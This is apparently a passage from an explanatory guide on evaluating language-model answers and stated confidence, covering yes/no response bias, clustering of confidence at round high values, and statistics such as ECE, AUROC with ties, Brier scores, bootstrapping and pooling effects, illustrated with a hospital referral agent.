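- ability to tell cases apart: *d*′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*FA*)
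- criterion: *c* = −½ (*z*(*H*) + *z*(*FA*))

The function *z* converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve. A positive criterion means a lean towards "no". The formulas assume that the evidence for ill and healthy patients follows two normal distributions with equal spread.

The referral agent, with *H* = 0.8 and *FA* = 0.1, has a *d*′ of 2.12 and a criterion of 0.22. Suppose a new wording moves the criterion by 0.5 in either direction and leaves *d*′ unchanged. For the same 1,000 patients, 100 of them ill, the expected errors would be as follows, with a missed case again counting as nine false alarms:

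| Criterion | Missed cases | False alarms | Accuracy | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.72 (more "no") | 37 | 34 | 92.9% | 367 |
| 0.22 (original) | 20 | 90 | 89.0% | 270 |
| −0.28 (more "yes") | 9 | 196 | 79.5% | 277 |

The wording that produces more noes does the most harm but also has the highest accuracy, so a developer who chose prompts by accuracy alone would pick it. The AUROC of the underlying evidence would be the same in all three rows, which is why *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) recommends estimating the criterion separately.

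Real prompt changes nearly fit this pattern. *Represented but misread* (2026) reports experiments that deliberately changed how readily models gave a particular answer. The criterion moved reliably in all 14 comparisons where no condition had answers at the extremes, while *d*′ moved in three. On Braun's legal questions, the plain yes-or-no version produced more correct noes and more wrong noes than the neutral version in all five models. For GPT-4o, correct noes rose by 48% and wrong noes by 29%, while for Llama 3.3 70B the increases were 20% and 80%.

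### Checking a prompt for bias

A developer can test for these effects by asking the question in both directions and swapping the labels. For the referral agent, one prompt would ask whether the patient has the condition and another whether the patient is free of it. Each prompt should run in a fresh context, with "yes" listed first in half of the runs and "no" first in the other half. Another set of runs should replace "yes" and "no" with letters, with each letter meaning "yes" half the time, because Huang's results show that a balanced yes-or-no test can miss a pull towards the affirmative verdict.

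Suppose the agent answers "yes" in four of ten runs when asked whether the patient has the illness, and "no" in eight of ten when asked whether the patient is free of it. Its answers point to illness in 40% of runs under the first wording and 80% under the second. The agent is leaning towards "no", and the patient is a close case that a doctor should review. Averaging the two figures cancels the lean if it is equally strong in both wordings. The result, 60%, is the share of answers that point to illness, which is different from the patient's chance of being ill.

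The reversed question needs careful wording. Hasan and colleagues compared questions such as "Is it incorrect that...?" with "Is it not correct that...?", which are logically equivalent. Claude Opus 4.7 answered "yes" to 10% of the first kind and 66% of the second, perhaps because "Is it not correct...?" can sound like a request for agreement. "Free of the condition" is therefore safer wording than "does not have the condition". Questions about actions are harder to reverse, because someone indifferent to a referral might neither approve of it nor oppose it.

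Another option is to let the agent state its decision in its own words and have a second model classify the statement. When Huang tried this, two classifying models agreed on 99.3% of the responses that both scored, and never assigned opposite decisions. The free-text decisions also closely followed the models' graded ratings (median correlation 0.87).

Consistent answers can still be wrong, as the ChatGPT experiment showed. If the hospital has past cases with known diagnoses, it should also count the missed cases and false alarms under each wording, then choose the wording whose errors would do the least harm there.

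## Why do stated confidence scores cluster at round high values?

Language models that can give any whole number from 0 to 100 as their confidence usually write 90, 95 or 100. In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) measured this clustering in six models using three datasets: 1,000 four-choice knowledge questions, 1,319 arithmetic word problems and 817 multiple-choice questions about common misconceptions. The prompt asked for an answer, then a whole number from 0 (no confidence) to 100 (absolute certainty).

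| Model | Commonest score (share of answers) | Share of the three commonest scores | Distinct scores used | Entropy (bits) | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 95 (42.1%) | 85.3% | 21 | 1.42 | 81% | 0.88 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 90 (35.6%) | 78.2% | 28 | 1.88 | 76% | 0.84 |
| Qwen3-235B | 95 (51.2%) | 88.6% | 19 | 1.12 | 79% | 0.82 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 90 (38.9%) | 81.5% | 24 | 1.71 | 72% | 0.80 |
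| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100 (68.4%) | 92.1% | 17 | 0.95 | 78% | 0.79 |
| Qwen3-30B | 100 (55.8%) | 90.3% | 15 | 1.01 | 68% | 0.74 |

The models used between 15 and 28 of the 101 available values, and 89–97% of their scores were multiples of five. The most common score differed between models, even between the two from Alibaba's Qwen family.

Entropy summarises how widely the scores spread. If *p* is the share of answers that receive a given score, the entropy is

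H = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*,

where the sum runs over all the scores. A model that always wrote 95 would have an entropy of 0 bits. Two equally common scores give 1 bit, four give 2 bits, and all 101 values in equal use would give 6.66 bits. The entropies in the table look too low for the shares next to them. A distribution with 68.4% of answers on one score and 92.1% on three must have an entropy of at least 1.37 bits, but the table gives 0.95 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The shares show the concentration clearly enough without the entropy.

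The models always chose the most probable token in this test, which could exaggerate the clustering. Random sampling reduced the clustering only slightly, and GPT-5.2 still gave confidence scores that were multiples of five in 88.1% of its answers to the knowledge questions.

### Three separate faults

Stated confidence scores can be too high, take too few values, or be unrelated to correctness. These faults often occur together but have different consequences.

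A confidence score is too high when it exceeds the accuracy of the answers given that score. GPT-5.2 was right in 85% of the cases where it gave a score of 95, and Gemini 3.1 Pro was right in 79% of the cases where it gave a score of 100. If the gap between score and accuracy is stable, recalibration can correct it.

Using only a few values is less serious in itself. When every "yes" from the referral agent was scored at 47% and every "no" at 98%, the scores were well calibrated and had an AUROC of 0.86. But having few values creates ties, so a doctor who has time to review 50 of 1,000 files can't pick out the 50 least certain if 400 files share the lowest score.

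Scores that are unrelated to correctness can't help her choose. Recalibration can lower them to the average accuracy, but every file would then have roughly the same probability. In *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails*, Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026) similarly distinguish overconfidence in answer-token probabilities from "polarization", in which almost all the probability goes to one answer for every question. They point out that recalibration can't recover information the scores have lost.

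The AUROCs in the table suggest that the six models' scores were too high and took few values, but still ranked right answers above wrong ones fairly well. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the other figures contradict this. Out of every 1,000 answers, 780 were right and 684 had a score of 100. At 79% accuracy, about 540 of those 684 were right and 144 were wrong, which leaves 240 right and 76 wrong answers with lower scores. Even if all 240 ranked above all 76, the AUROC would be only

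(540 × 76 + ½ × 540 × 144 + 240 × 76) / (780 × 220) ≈ 0.57,

well below the 0.79 that Dai and Wang report. Averaging over three datasets might explain part of the gap, since the figures within each dataset could differ. But the averages themselves don't quite add up. For Qwen3-30B, the accuracies on the three datasets are 72%, 62% and 58%, with a mean of 64%, while the main table gives 68%. It is therefore uncertain how much information these scores held about correctness, although the clustering itself is plain.

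### Changing the scale

To find out what drives the clustering, Dai and Wang changed the scale and kept the rest of the prompt the same. They converted each score to its position between the ends of its scale, so that 15 on a scale from 0 to 20 became 0.75. They then chose a cut-off and compared the share of right answers above it (*H*) with the share of wrong answers above it (*F*). Their main measure is

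meta-d′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*),

with the same function *z* as in signal detection theory. If 80% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones are above the cut-off, meta-d′ is 1.68. If the two shares are equal, it is zero. The table gives the averages over the three datasets for some of the scales.

| Model | 0–5 | 0–20 | 0–100 | 60–100 | 0–73 | 3–38 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 1.68 | 1.92 | 1.84 | 1.38 | 1.71 | 1.45 |
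| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.41 | 1.73 | 1.65 | 1.25 | 1.52 | 1.28 |
| Qwen3-235B | 1.39 | 1.62 | 1.51 | 1.05 | 1.38 | 1.12 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 1.28 | 1.55 | 1.52 | 1.18 | 1.38 | 1.14 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.30 | 1.52 | 1.42 | 1.12 | 1.28 | 0.95 |
| Qwen3-30B | 1.08 | 1.34 | 1.22 | 0.85 | 1.05 | 0.78 |

The 0-to-20 scale did best for all six models, and also for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a smaller model that Dai and Wang added for this comparison. It has 21 steps, as many as there are multiples of five from 0 to 100, so switching to it from the 0-to-100 scale mainly removes values that the models hardly ever wrote. The results didn't get worse, which suggests that the other 80 values carried almost no information. Among the five regular scales, which ran from 0 to 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100, the 0-to-5 scale did worst, so the models could apparently make more distinctions than six steps allow.

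Dai and Wang next raised the lower end of the scale to 20, 40 and 60, and told the model each time that the lowest number meant no confidence. Raising it to 20 made little difference. On a scale from 60 to 100, an answer that would have received 50 on the ordinary scale should receive 80, but the scores clustered towards the top.

The central 90% of GPT-5.2's scores spanned about 12 points on the ordinary scale and about 3 on the scale with the new lower end. The span would have stayed at 12 points if the model had ignored the new lower end, and would have shrunk to 5 if it had rescaled its scores correctly. Dai and Wang conclude that the models' high scores come from a preference for certain tokens. The narrower span suggests that the models reacted to the new range but did not use it as the prompt described.

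Models' confidence scores still cluster at round numbers when the scale is irregular. On scales from 0 to 73, 14 to 86 and 7 to 79, between 69% and 83% of the scores were multiples of five, although only about a fifth of the available numbers are. On a scale from 3 to 38, the share was 58–68%, and despite the instructions, 9–21% of the scores fell outside the range by more than 5% of its width. The clustering therefore seems to depend on the numbers themselves rather than on their positions on the scale. This doesn't by itself show that the scores are arbitrary, because rounding can be a reasonable way to express a rough estimate.

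### What meta-d′ measures here

Psychologists developed meta-*d*′ for tasks with two possible answers, such as deciding which of two lights is brighter. The researcher computes *d*′ from the answers alone. Meta-*d*′ is the *d*′ at which an ideal judge would produce the observed relation between confidence and correctness. The ratio of meta-*d*′ to *d*′ measures how much of the information behind the answers is also reflected in the confidence ratings.

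The usual calculation of *d*′ requires a pair of alternatives, so it doesn't apply to arithmetic problems or four-choice questions. Dai and Wang's formulas compute both *d*′ and meta-d′ from the confidence scores, using the same two shares at different cut-offs. If the cut-offs were equal, the ratio of meta-d′ to *d*′ would be exactly 1 for any set of scores. GPT-5.2's ratio of 0.92 on the ordinary scale therefore doesn't mean that its confidence captured 92% of the information behind its answers. The meta-d′ values are easier to interpret, as a measure of how well the scores separate right answers from wrong ones at one cut-off.

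Where that cut-off falls also affects how the scales compare. Dai and Wang used cut-offs at 0.9 and 0.95 of the scale and counted only scores above them as high confidence. At the 0.9 cut-off, high confidence means 91 to 100 on the ordinary scale, 19 or 20 on the scale from 0 to 20, and only 10 on the scale from 0 to 10. A score of 95 counts as high on the ordinary scale but not on the scale from 60 to 100, where it converts to 0.875. Many answers share one score, so moving that score across the cut-off can change *H* and *F* considerably even if the answers keep the same ranking.

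This makes the advantage of the 0–20 scale uncertain, because the gains in meta-d′ were only 0.03 to 0.12. Calibration error also fell by 0.02 to 0.04 on that scale, but that measure depends on the level of the scores as well as their spread. AUROC would give a fairer comparison of how well each scale ranks the answers, because it uses every possible cut-off.

Ghosh and colleagues found the same clustering in much smaller models, which wrote 90 or higher in 13,121 of 15,000 responses (87%) when asked for their confidence as a whole number from 0 to 100. The experiment also asked for confidence as one of five labels, from "certain" to "no idea", and as a decision to answer or pass, where a right answer earned 1 point, a wrong one lost 2 and a pass earned nothing. The format of the question mattered, as confidence in one format was at most weakly correlated with confidence in another, with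 rank correlations between −0.07 and 0.25.

Under these rules, answering is worthwhile whenever the chance of being right is above two thirds. At 90% confidence, answering would gain 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 2 = 0.7 points on average. But the models passed on 26.8% of the questions for which they had written 90 or more. Either they didn't use the number as a probability, or they didn't apply the scoring rule to it. The experiment compared numbers with labels and decisions, so it doesn't show whether a scale from 0 to 20 is better than one from 0 to 100.

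### High scores in other tasks

The clustering also appears when the scale has only nine steps and the task has no single right answer. In *Zero-shot Large Language Models for Automatic Readability Assessment*, Grossman and Chen (2026) had models rate how difficult texts were to read and state, from 1 to 9, how confident they were that their ratings would agree with human ratings. Across 14 datasets, average confidence ranged from 7.2 to 8.2. Confidence scores were rarely below 7, even for excerpts from Greek schoolbooks, where the difficulty ratings were poor.

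Grossman and Chen calculated these scores by averaging the possible digits, weighted by their token probabilities, instead of using the digit the model wrote. This gives fractional scores and fewer ties, but the standard deviation within a dataset was still never above 0.5. A user who saw only the written digit would probably have seen an 8 in most cases.

Small differences between these high scores were still informative. In 10 of the 11 datasets where humans had graded each text, ratings agreed better with the human grades in the quarter of texts with the highest confidence than in the quarter with the lowest. The correlation was 0.17 higher on average. The exception was the Greek history books, where the high-confidence ratings agreed less well.

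The scores were less reliable for comparisons between languages. When Llama 3.1 70B had to pick the simpler of two encyclopaedia articles, it was right for 94.7% of the French pairs and 88.7% of the English ones, but its average confidence was lower in French (7.6, compared with 8.0 in English). These data show that high, tightly clustered scores can still be of some use, but not whether the confidence was too high in the strict sense, because a score of 8 out of 9 is not a probability.

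The results on scientific questions were worse. Müller and colleagues tested open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters on seven datasets, including school science, physics and chemistry calculations, and graduate-level questions. After each long answer, the model estimated the probability that the answer was correct. The models used a small set of mostly high scores. Among instruction-tuned models, which are trained to follow requests, these scores had no relation to accuracy. Some reasoning models did slightly better, especially OpenAI's gpt-oss family.

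### Proposed causes

Researchers have suggested several causes for the clustering, but most remain conjecture. A complete explanation would have to account for both why the scores are round and why they are high, which may have different causes.

Numbers such as 90, 95 and 100 are probably more common in a model's training text than 87 or 93, which would make the model more likely to write them. Dai and Wang favour this explanation. It fits the finding that models still favour multiples of five on irregular scales and under random sampling. When Dai and Wang used a scale from 0 to 97, which removes 100 but barely changes the range, meta-d′ fell slightly for every model. However, they didn't count the numbers in any training text, so they tested the explanation only indirectly.

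Frequency alone also can't explain why the scores are high, since numbers such as 10, 20 and 50 are round and common too. The readability scores are also hard to explain by frequency, because small digits are generally more common in text than 8.

Models may copy the way people write about confidence. People often write "I'm 95% sure" and rarely "I'm 37% sure", and they may mean the figure as emphasis rather than as an estimate. Copying this habit would explain why models' scores are round and high. The explanation is less convincing for the readability task, because people don't commonly rate their confidence as 8 out of 9. Müller and colleagues link the clustering to the composition of the training data, but didn't test this. A direct test would compare the percentages that people write next to words such as "confident" with the scores that a model gives after training on the same text.

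**Training may reward sounding confident.** After initial training on text, developers usually train a model on examples of good responses and judgements of which responses are better. If the people or programs judging responses prefer a confident tone, the model could learn to express high confidence regardless of what it knows. Scoring rules could have a similar effect. *I-CALM* (Zong, Li and colleagues, 2026) takes up the argument that ordinary tests reward guessing. If a right answer earns 1 point, and a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn nothing, a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, so a model scores higher by always guessing. This explains why a model would answer when unsure, but it doesn't directly explain why the model would then state its confidence as 95 rather than 10.

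The closest evidence concerns answer-token probabilities. Müller and colleagues used multiple-choice questions to compare models before and after instruction tuning. In most model families, though not Mistral's, the tuned versions put almost all the probability on one option. Among reasoning models, those from DeepSeek and Qwen kept more of the probability spread across the options than gpt-oss or Mistral's Magistral did. These differences suggest that later training matters, but the developers don't disclose enough about it for readers to identify which step is responsible.

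Müller and colleagues also left the untuned models out of the part of the study on written confidence scores, because those models couldn't handle the long answers well enough. The effect of preference training on written scores is therefore still conjecture in their study. Testing it would require collecting scores from one model at several stages of its training, on a task it can handle at every stage.

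**Scores may depend too little on the answer.** A model may also become more confident in a claim simply because the claim is in the prompt. *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors* (Wang and Stengel-Eskin, 2025) calls this "suggestibility". A model that knows nothing about an actor might give 60% confidence to the claim that he was born in 1980 and, in a separate prompt, 60% to the claim that he was born in 1990. Both claims can't be true, so the two probabilities should add up to at most 100%.

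Wang and Stengel-Eskin tested this idea on 1,000 trivia questions with the open model Qwen3-8B. For each question, they collected the model's answer and several alternatives, then asked in separate prompts whether each was correct. They measured confidence as the probability of "Yes" relative to "No". They then added up these scores, giving less weight to answers that overlapped or didn't contradict the original.

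The total should depend on why the model gets a question wrong. If it detects that it lacks the answer, it should reject every answer, and the total should be lower than for questions it gets right. If it has learned a false answer, it should accept only that one, and the total should be about the same. If it tends to accept whatever answer it is shown, it should accept several, and the total should be higher. The model rejected every answer to many of the questions it got wrong, but it often accepted several answers to the others, so both the mean and the median total were higher than for the questions it got right.

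This is the most direct test of a cause, but it used wrong answers as a stand-in for lack of knowledge, covered one small model and measured a token probability rather than a written number. Wang and Stengel-Eskin also found that a correction based on the total improved written scores, which is evidence that those scores are suggestible too. Suggestibility can explain why wrong answers get high scores, but not why the scores are round.

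Other experiments show that habit does not fully explain written scores. *Are Large Language Models More Honest in Their Probabilistic or Verbalized Confidence?* (2024) compared the scores that models wrote with confidence based on their token probabilities. The correlation was low for individual answers but usually much higher after the researchers grouped the answers into ten confidence levels. It also varied by dataset, and for one GPT model the two measures rose together on one dataset but were almost unrelated on another. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) found that a model's internal activations explain part of the variation in its written scores that token probabilities do not. If the scores were only common numbers or stock phrases, they would not vary with the model's internal state in this way. Habit may therefore determine which numbers a model tends to write, while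 its choice among them still depends partly on the question and the answer.

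## How can one test whether a confidence score carries information?

High, tightly clustered scores can still rank right answers above wrong ones, so a hospital has to compare its agent's scores with results to judge them. For each past case, an evaluator needs the agent's answer on whether to refer the patient, its confidence score, and the later diagnosis that showed whether the answer was right. She needs diagnoses for patients who got a "no" too, because if the hospital investigated only the patients the agent recommended referring, she would never find the missed cases.

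With these records, she can test the scores as follows:

1. Count the right and wrong answers at each score value.
2. Compute the AUROC, counting ties as half.
3. Compare the Brier score with that of a constant equal to the overall accuracy.
4. Resample the cases to get an interval for the AUROC.
5. Shuffle the scores among the cases to see how often chance would do as well.

### Accuracy at each score

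Suppose the agent has made 200 recommendations and used only three scores.

| Score | Answers | Right | Wrong | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 120 | 90 | 30 | 75% |
| 90% | 60 | 42 | 18 | 70% |
| 85% | 20 | 13 | 7 | 65% |
| All | 200 | 145 | 55 | 72.5% |

Accuracy rises with the score, which looks encouraging, but every score is 20 points too high. If *n* is the number of answers in a group and *N* the total, the expected calibration error is

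ECE = Σ (*n* / *N*) × |accuracy − average confidence|,

where the sum runs over the groups. Here it is 0.6 × 0.20 + 0.3 × 0.20 + 0.1 × 0.20 = 0.20. Because all the gaps are in the same direction, the evaluator could have found this figure by subtracting the overall accuracy of 72.5% from the average confidence of 92.5%. She wouldn't have needed to know which answer had which score.

Subtracting 20 points from every score would reduce the ECE to zero without making the scores any better at identifying errors. The same happened with real data in *Estimating Uncertainty of Omnimodal Large Language Models via External Omnimodal Embeddings* (Ghinassi, La and Ong, 2026), where Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite answered questions about images, audio and video, then rated its confidence on a five-level scale. Recalibration reduced the ECE of these ratings from 0.251 to 0.009, but their AUROC was only 0.53.

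Training can also lower ECE without raising AUROC. Wang and colleagues, who recommend reporting both, found this when they trained the open model Qwen3-8B with a method that rewards a low squared error between stated confidence and correctness. The model had mostly moved its answers from some common confidence scores to others.

### AUROC with ties

To compute the AUROC, the evaluator pairs every right answer with every wrong one:

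AUROC = (pairs in which the right answer has the higher score + ½ × tied pairs) / all pairs.

The 145 right and 55 wrong answers form 7,975 pairs. The 90 right answers at 95% have higher scores than the 25 wrong answers at 90% or 85%, and the 42 right answers at 90% have higher scores than the 7 wrong ones at 85%. That makes 90 × 25 + 42 × 7 = 2,544 pairs. Another 90 × 30 + 42 × 18 + 13 × 7 = 3,547 pairs are tied. The AUROC is therefore

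(2,544 + 1,773.5) / 7,975 ≈ 0.54.

Ties make up 44% of the pairs, so how they are counted matters. *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt* (2025) gives a formula that counts only the pairs in which the right answer has a strictly higher score. Taken literally, it would give 2,544 / 7,975, or 0.32, which looks much worse than chance. A constant score would get 0 instead of 0.5. Standard software gives half credit for ties, and testing custom code on a constant score will show whether it does the same.

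AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so an AUROC of 0.54 stays the same if every score drops by 20 points. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) prefers it to ECE and the Brier score because stated confidence is often on the wrong scale.

### Comparing Brier scores

With *c* for the score as a proportion and *y* for the result (1 or 0), the Brier score is

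Brier = (1 / *N*) Σ (*c* − *y*)².

At 95%, a right answer adds 0.05² = 0.0025 to the sum and a wrong one adds 0.95² = 0.9025. Over all 200 answers, the sum is 47.65, so the Brier score is 0.238. Assigning every answer 72.5%, the agent's overall accuracy, would score 0.725 × 0.275 = 0.199, which is lower and therefore better. Treated as probabilities, the agent's confidence scores were worse predictions than its overall accuracy alone.

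This comparison doesn't prove that the scores are uninformative, because they lose points for being too high. To remove that penalty, the evaluator can replace each score with the accuracy of its group, so that 95% becomes 75%, 90% becomes 70% and 85% becomes 65%. The Brier score is then 0.198. The original score breaks down into

0.238 ≈ 0.199 + 0.040 − 0.001,

where 0.199 is the score of the constant, 0.040 is the penalty for being 20 points too high (0.20²) and 0.001 is the credit for separating better answers from worse ones.

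Even that small credit is doubtful. The group accuracies are calculated from the same 200 cases, so replacing the scores with them can never do worse than using the constant. If the evaluator shuffled the scores at random and repeated the calculation, the average credit would be 0.002, which is more than the credit for the agent's actual scores.

The choice of constant affects the conclusion. In *Confidence Bench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) test 15 models on 200 four-choice questions. Their baseline is 0.1875, the expected Brier score of someone who guesses at random and always reports 25% confidence. Five models did worse. But the baseline assumes an accuracy of 25%, and most models were right more often. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was right 82.7% of the time, so always reporting 82.7% confidence would have scored 0.143. Its score of 0.103 beats this stricter baseline too,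 which means its confidence scores carried information.

Some of that information may have been easy to obtain. A quarter of the questions were about facts that a model could hardly have access to, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day, and the stronger models usually gave 25% confidence on these. A model can beat a constant confidence score by giving lower confidence on this type of question, even if its confidence doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones within any type.

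### Could the result be chance?

An AUROC of 0.54 from 200 cases might reflect a weak signal or none at all. The bootstrap estimates how much the AUROC would vary from one sample of cases to another. The evaluator draws 200 cases at random from the original 200, returning each before drawing the next, so some appear several times and others not at all. She computes the AUROC of this new sample, repeats this a few thousand times and takes the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

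Kumaran used 1,000 such resamples. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) used 2,000 and discarded any whose answers were all right or all wrong, because the AUROC is then undefined. To compare two scores for the same answers, the evaluator should compute both AUROCs on each resample and take the difference. Two scores usually fail on many of the same cases, so the difference varies less than either AUROC alone.

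For the 200 recommendations, a common formula that assumes no ties gives a standard error of about 0.045 for the AUROC, and a calculation that allows for ties gives 0.041. Either way, the 95% interval runs from about 0.46 to 0.62. The sample is too small to decide whether the scores are useful, because the interval includes both 0.5, which is chance level, and 0.6, at which the scores might be somewhat useful.

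The resampling must treat cases as the unit. If the agent processed every file five times, the evaluator has 1,000 answers but only 200 patients, so she should draw whole files with all their runs. Repeated runs on the same cases can also make a result look more certain than it is. When Ghinassi and colleagues repeated their analysis 100 times with different data splits and tie-breaks, the AUROC of one stated-confidence method had a standard deviation of only 0.004. Resampling the questions gave a 95% interval from 0.568 to 0.601, which is a better guide to how the method would perform on new questions.

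A permutation test estimates how often uninformative scores would do as well as the real ones. The evaluator shuffles the 200 scores among the answers, leaving the results unchanged, computes the AUROC, and repeats this several thousand times. In this example, the AUROCs from shuffled scores would centre on 0.5 with a standard deviation of about 0.04. About 15% of them would be 0.54 or higher, giving a one-sided p-value of 0.15. The p-value would be about 0.30 if the evaluator also counted results equally far below 0.5. A hospital that tests 20 prompts should expect about one p-value below 0.05 even if all the scores are uninformative.

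With about 750 cases in the same proportions, the interval would just exclude 0.5, but the scores would still have little practical use. A doctor who reviewed the 20 answers scored at 85% would find 7 errors, while 20 answers picked at random would contain 5.5 on average. If she reviewed the 80 answers scored below 95%, she would find 25 errors, compared with an average of 22 in 80 picked at random.

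An AUROC above 0.5 can also come from very few answers. *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3-9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026) found values between 0.53 and 0.68 in small models that gave most of their answers the maximum score. The AUROC exceeded 0.5 only because of the 3–13% of answers with lower scores. Suppose 30% of a model's answers are wrong, 97% of its answers have the top score, and the other 3% are all wrong. The AUROC is then 0.55. A doctor would benefit from checking the 3%, but 90% of the errors would be among the answers with the top score, where the scores can't help her tell wrong answers from correct ones.

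### The pooling error

Tests often combine cases of different difficulty, which can make a score look better at finding errors than it is. Suppose a hospital tests its agent on 100 easy files, of which it gets 90 right, and 100 hard files, of which it gets 50 right. The agent writes 95 on every easy file and 85 on every hard one. Within each set, all the scores are the same, so the AUROC is 0.5. When the evaluator pools the sets, there are 140 right and 60 wrong answers:

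| Pair | Number | Credit |
|---|---|---|
| Right easy, wrong hard | 90 × 50 = 4,500 | 4,500 |
| Right easy, wrong easy (tied) | 90 × 10 = 900 | 450 |
| Right hard, wrong hard (tied) | 50 × 50 = 2,500 | 1,250 |
| Right hard, wrong easy | 50 × 10 = 500 | 0 |
| Total | 8,400 | 6,200 |

The pooled AUROC is 6,200 / 8,400, or 0.74. More generally, if *w* is the share of pairs in which both answers come from the same set, then

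pooled AUROC = *w* × (AUROC within sets) + (1 − *w*) × (AUROC between sets).

Here, *w* is 0.40, and the AUROC is 0.5 within sets and 0.9 between sets. All of the apparent skill comes from pairs of one easy file and one hard file.

The pooled figure is valid for a doctor who receives a mixed pile of files and knows nothing else about them, because she could use the scores to pick out the riskier ones. But if she can already see which files are hard, for example because they concern a rare condition, the scores give her no new information. To account for this, the evaluator should compute the AUROC within each type of case and average the results, and in the permutation test should shuffle the scores only among cases of the same type.

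The pooled figure can change which method appears best. Ghinassi and colleagues used four sets of questions, on which answer accuracy ranged from about 40% to over 80%. For the open model MiniCPM-o 4.5, asking the model for the probability that its answer was correct gave a pooled AUROC of 0.698, compared with 0.650 for a score based on the content of the model's reasoning. When the researchers instead averaged the AUROCs of the four sets, the two methods were nearly equal, with 0.656 for the stated probability and 0.660 for the other score.

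The same problem arises when a model answers each question many times. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes two questions with ten answers each. On the first, nine answers are right and all ten score 1. On the second, one answer is right and all ten score 0. The pooled AUROC is 0.9, but the score can't distinguish right answers from wrong ones on either question.

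The experiments used scores based on token probabilities, not stated confidence, with five open models on mathematical and scientific questions. For every model and type of score, the scores were better at identifying which questions the model tended to get right than which of its answers to a single question were right. For gpt-oss-20b, the scores were close to chance at the second task. A hospital could use such a score to decide which files need a doctor, but it shouldn't rely on the score to choose the best of several runs on one file.

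### Testing yeses and noes separately

Yes and no answers also differ in accuracy. When every "yes" from the referral agent was scored at 47% and every "no" at 98%, the AUROC of 0.86 came entirely from this difference. The AUROC within each kind of answer was 0.5, so a doctor who knew how often each answer was correct would learn nothing more from the scores than from the answer itself.

Suppose the agent instead attaches a confidence of either 95% or 60% to each of the 1,000 answers.

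| Answer and confidence | Patients with the condition | Patients without it | Share of answers right | Implied chance of illness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes", 95% | 60 | 30 | 67% | 95% |
| "Yes", 60% | 20 | 60 | 25% | 60% |
| "No", 60% | 15 | 110 | 88% | 40% |
| "No", 95% | 5 | 700 | 99% | 5% |

Confidence separates right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.71 among the yeses and 0.81 among the noes, so it is informative for both. But the scores aren't comparable between the two, since a "no" at 60% is right more often than a "yes" at 95%. A hospital that reviewed every answer with a confidence below 90% would check 125 noes, most of them right, and leave 30 false alarms unreviewed among the confident yeses.

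Testing the yeses and noes separately takes more data. Among the 1,000 files, only 20 of the 830 noes are wrong, so the AUROC for the noes is uncertain. The evaluator should report the number of right and wrong answers in each group, because the smaller number largely determines how precise the result can be.

### Ranking answers and ranking patients

The last column of the table gives the outcome probability, which is *c* after "yes" and 1 − *c* after "no". The evaluator tests how well this probability ranks patients by pairing those who have the condition with those who don't, instead of pairing right answers with wrong ones.

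The 1,000 files give 100 × 900 = 90,000 possible pairs, and the AUROC for ranking patients is 0.92. The yes-or-no answers alone give 0.85. If the agent had written 89% on every file, the converted scores would be 89% after every "yes" and 11% after every "no". The AUROC for ranking patients would still be 0.85, although the AUROC for ranking answers would be 0.5. The baseline for the 0.92 is therefore 0.85, not 0.5, and the confidence adds 0.07.

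A doctor needs to rank the patients to decide whom to see first, and to rank the agent's answers to decide which ones to check.

### Thresholds when scores are tied

An accuracy-rejection curve can show a hospital how many answers a doctor must review before the rest are accurate enough to use. To draw it, the evaluator removes the answers with the lowest confidence first and plots the accuracy of the remaining answers against the share removed. If the scores are informative, the curve rises.

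If a model gives only a few distinct confidence scores, a curve of accuracy against the share of answers rejected has only a few points. Merdjanovska and colleagues asked the open model Qwen3-32B to classify 872 film reviews as positive or negative and to state its confidence from 0 to 100. It used only eight values (60, 65, 70, 75, 85, 90, 95 and 98), and more than half of its scores were 95. Rejecting the 205 least confident answers gave an accuracy of 97.9% on the rest. The next possible cut-off rejected 345 answers and gave 98.7%, so anyone who required 98% had to reject about 40% of the reviews.

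The 98% target exaggerates the gap in coverage. An accuracy of 97.9% on the 667 remaining reviews means about 14 errors, and with one fewer, the first cut-off would have met the target.

Ties can also distort comparisons between methods. Researchers often summarise the curve by the area under it, the AUARC, and must decide how to join the points. Linear interpolation uses straight lines, as if accuracy improved steadily between cut-offs. Stepwise interpolation holds accuracy constant until the next cut-off. Merdjanovska and colleagues applied both interpolations to five methods and averaged the results over the film reviews and three other classification tasks.

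| Method | AUARC, linear (rank) | AUARC, stepwise (rank) | AUROC | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling agreement over four runs | 0.808 (1) | 0.683 (5) | 0.573 | 4.0 |
| Stated confidence | 0.758 (2) | 0.713 (4) | 0.661 | 1.7 |
| Stated confidence in the two likeliest labels | 0.757 (3) | 0.731 (2) | 0.689 | 2.3 |
| Stated confidence averaged over four runs | 0.741 (4) | 0.734 (1) | 0.678 | 6.8 |
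| Answer-token probability | 0.723 (5) | 0.723 (3) | 0.623 | 1.0 |

Linear interpolation moved sampling agreement from last place to first. With four runs, agreement can take at most four values, so it has the most ties. Answer-token probabilities have almost no ties, and their result was the same with or without interpolation. On Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for which token probabilities were unavailable, sampling agreement also moved from last of four methods to first.

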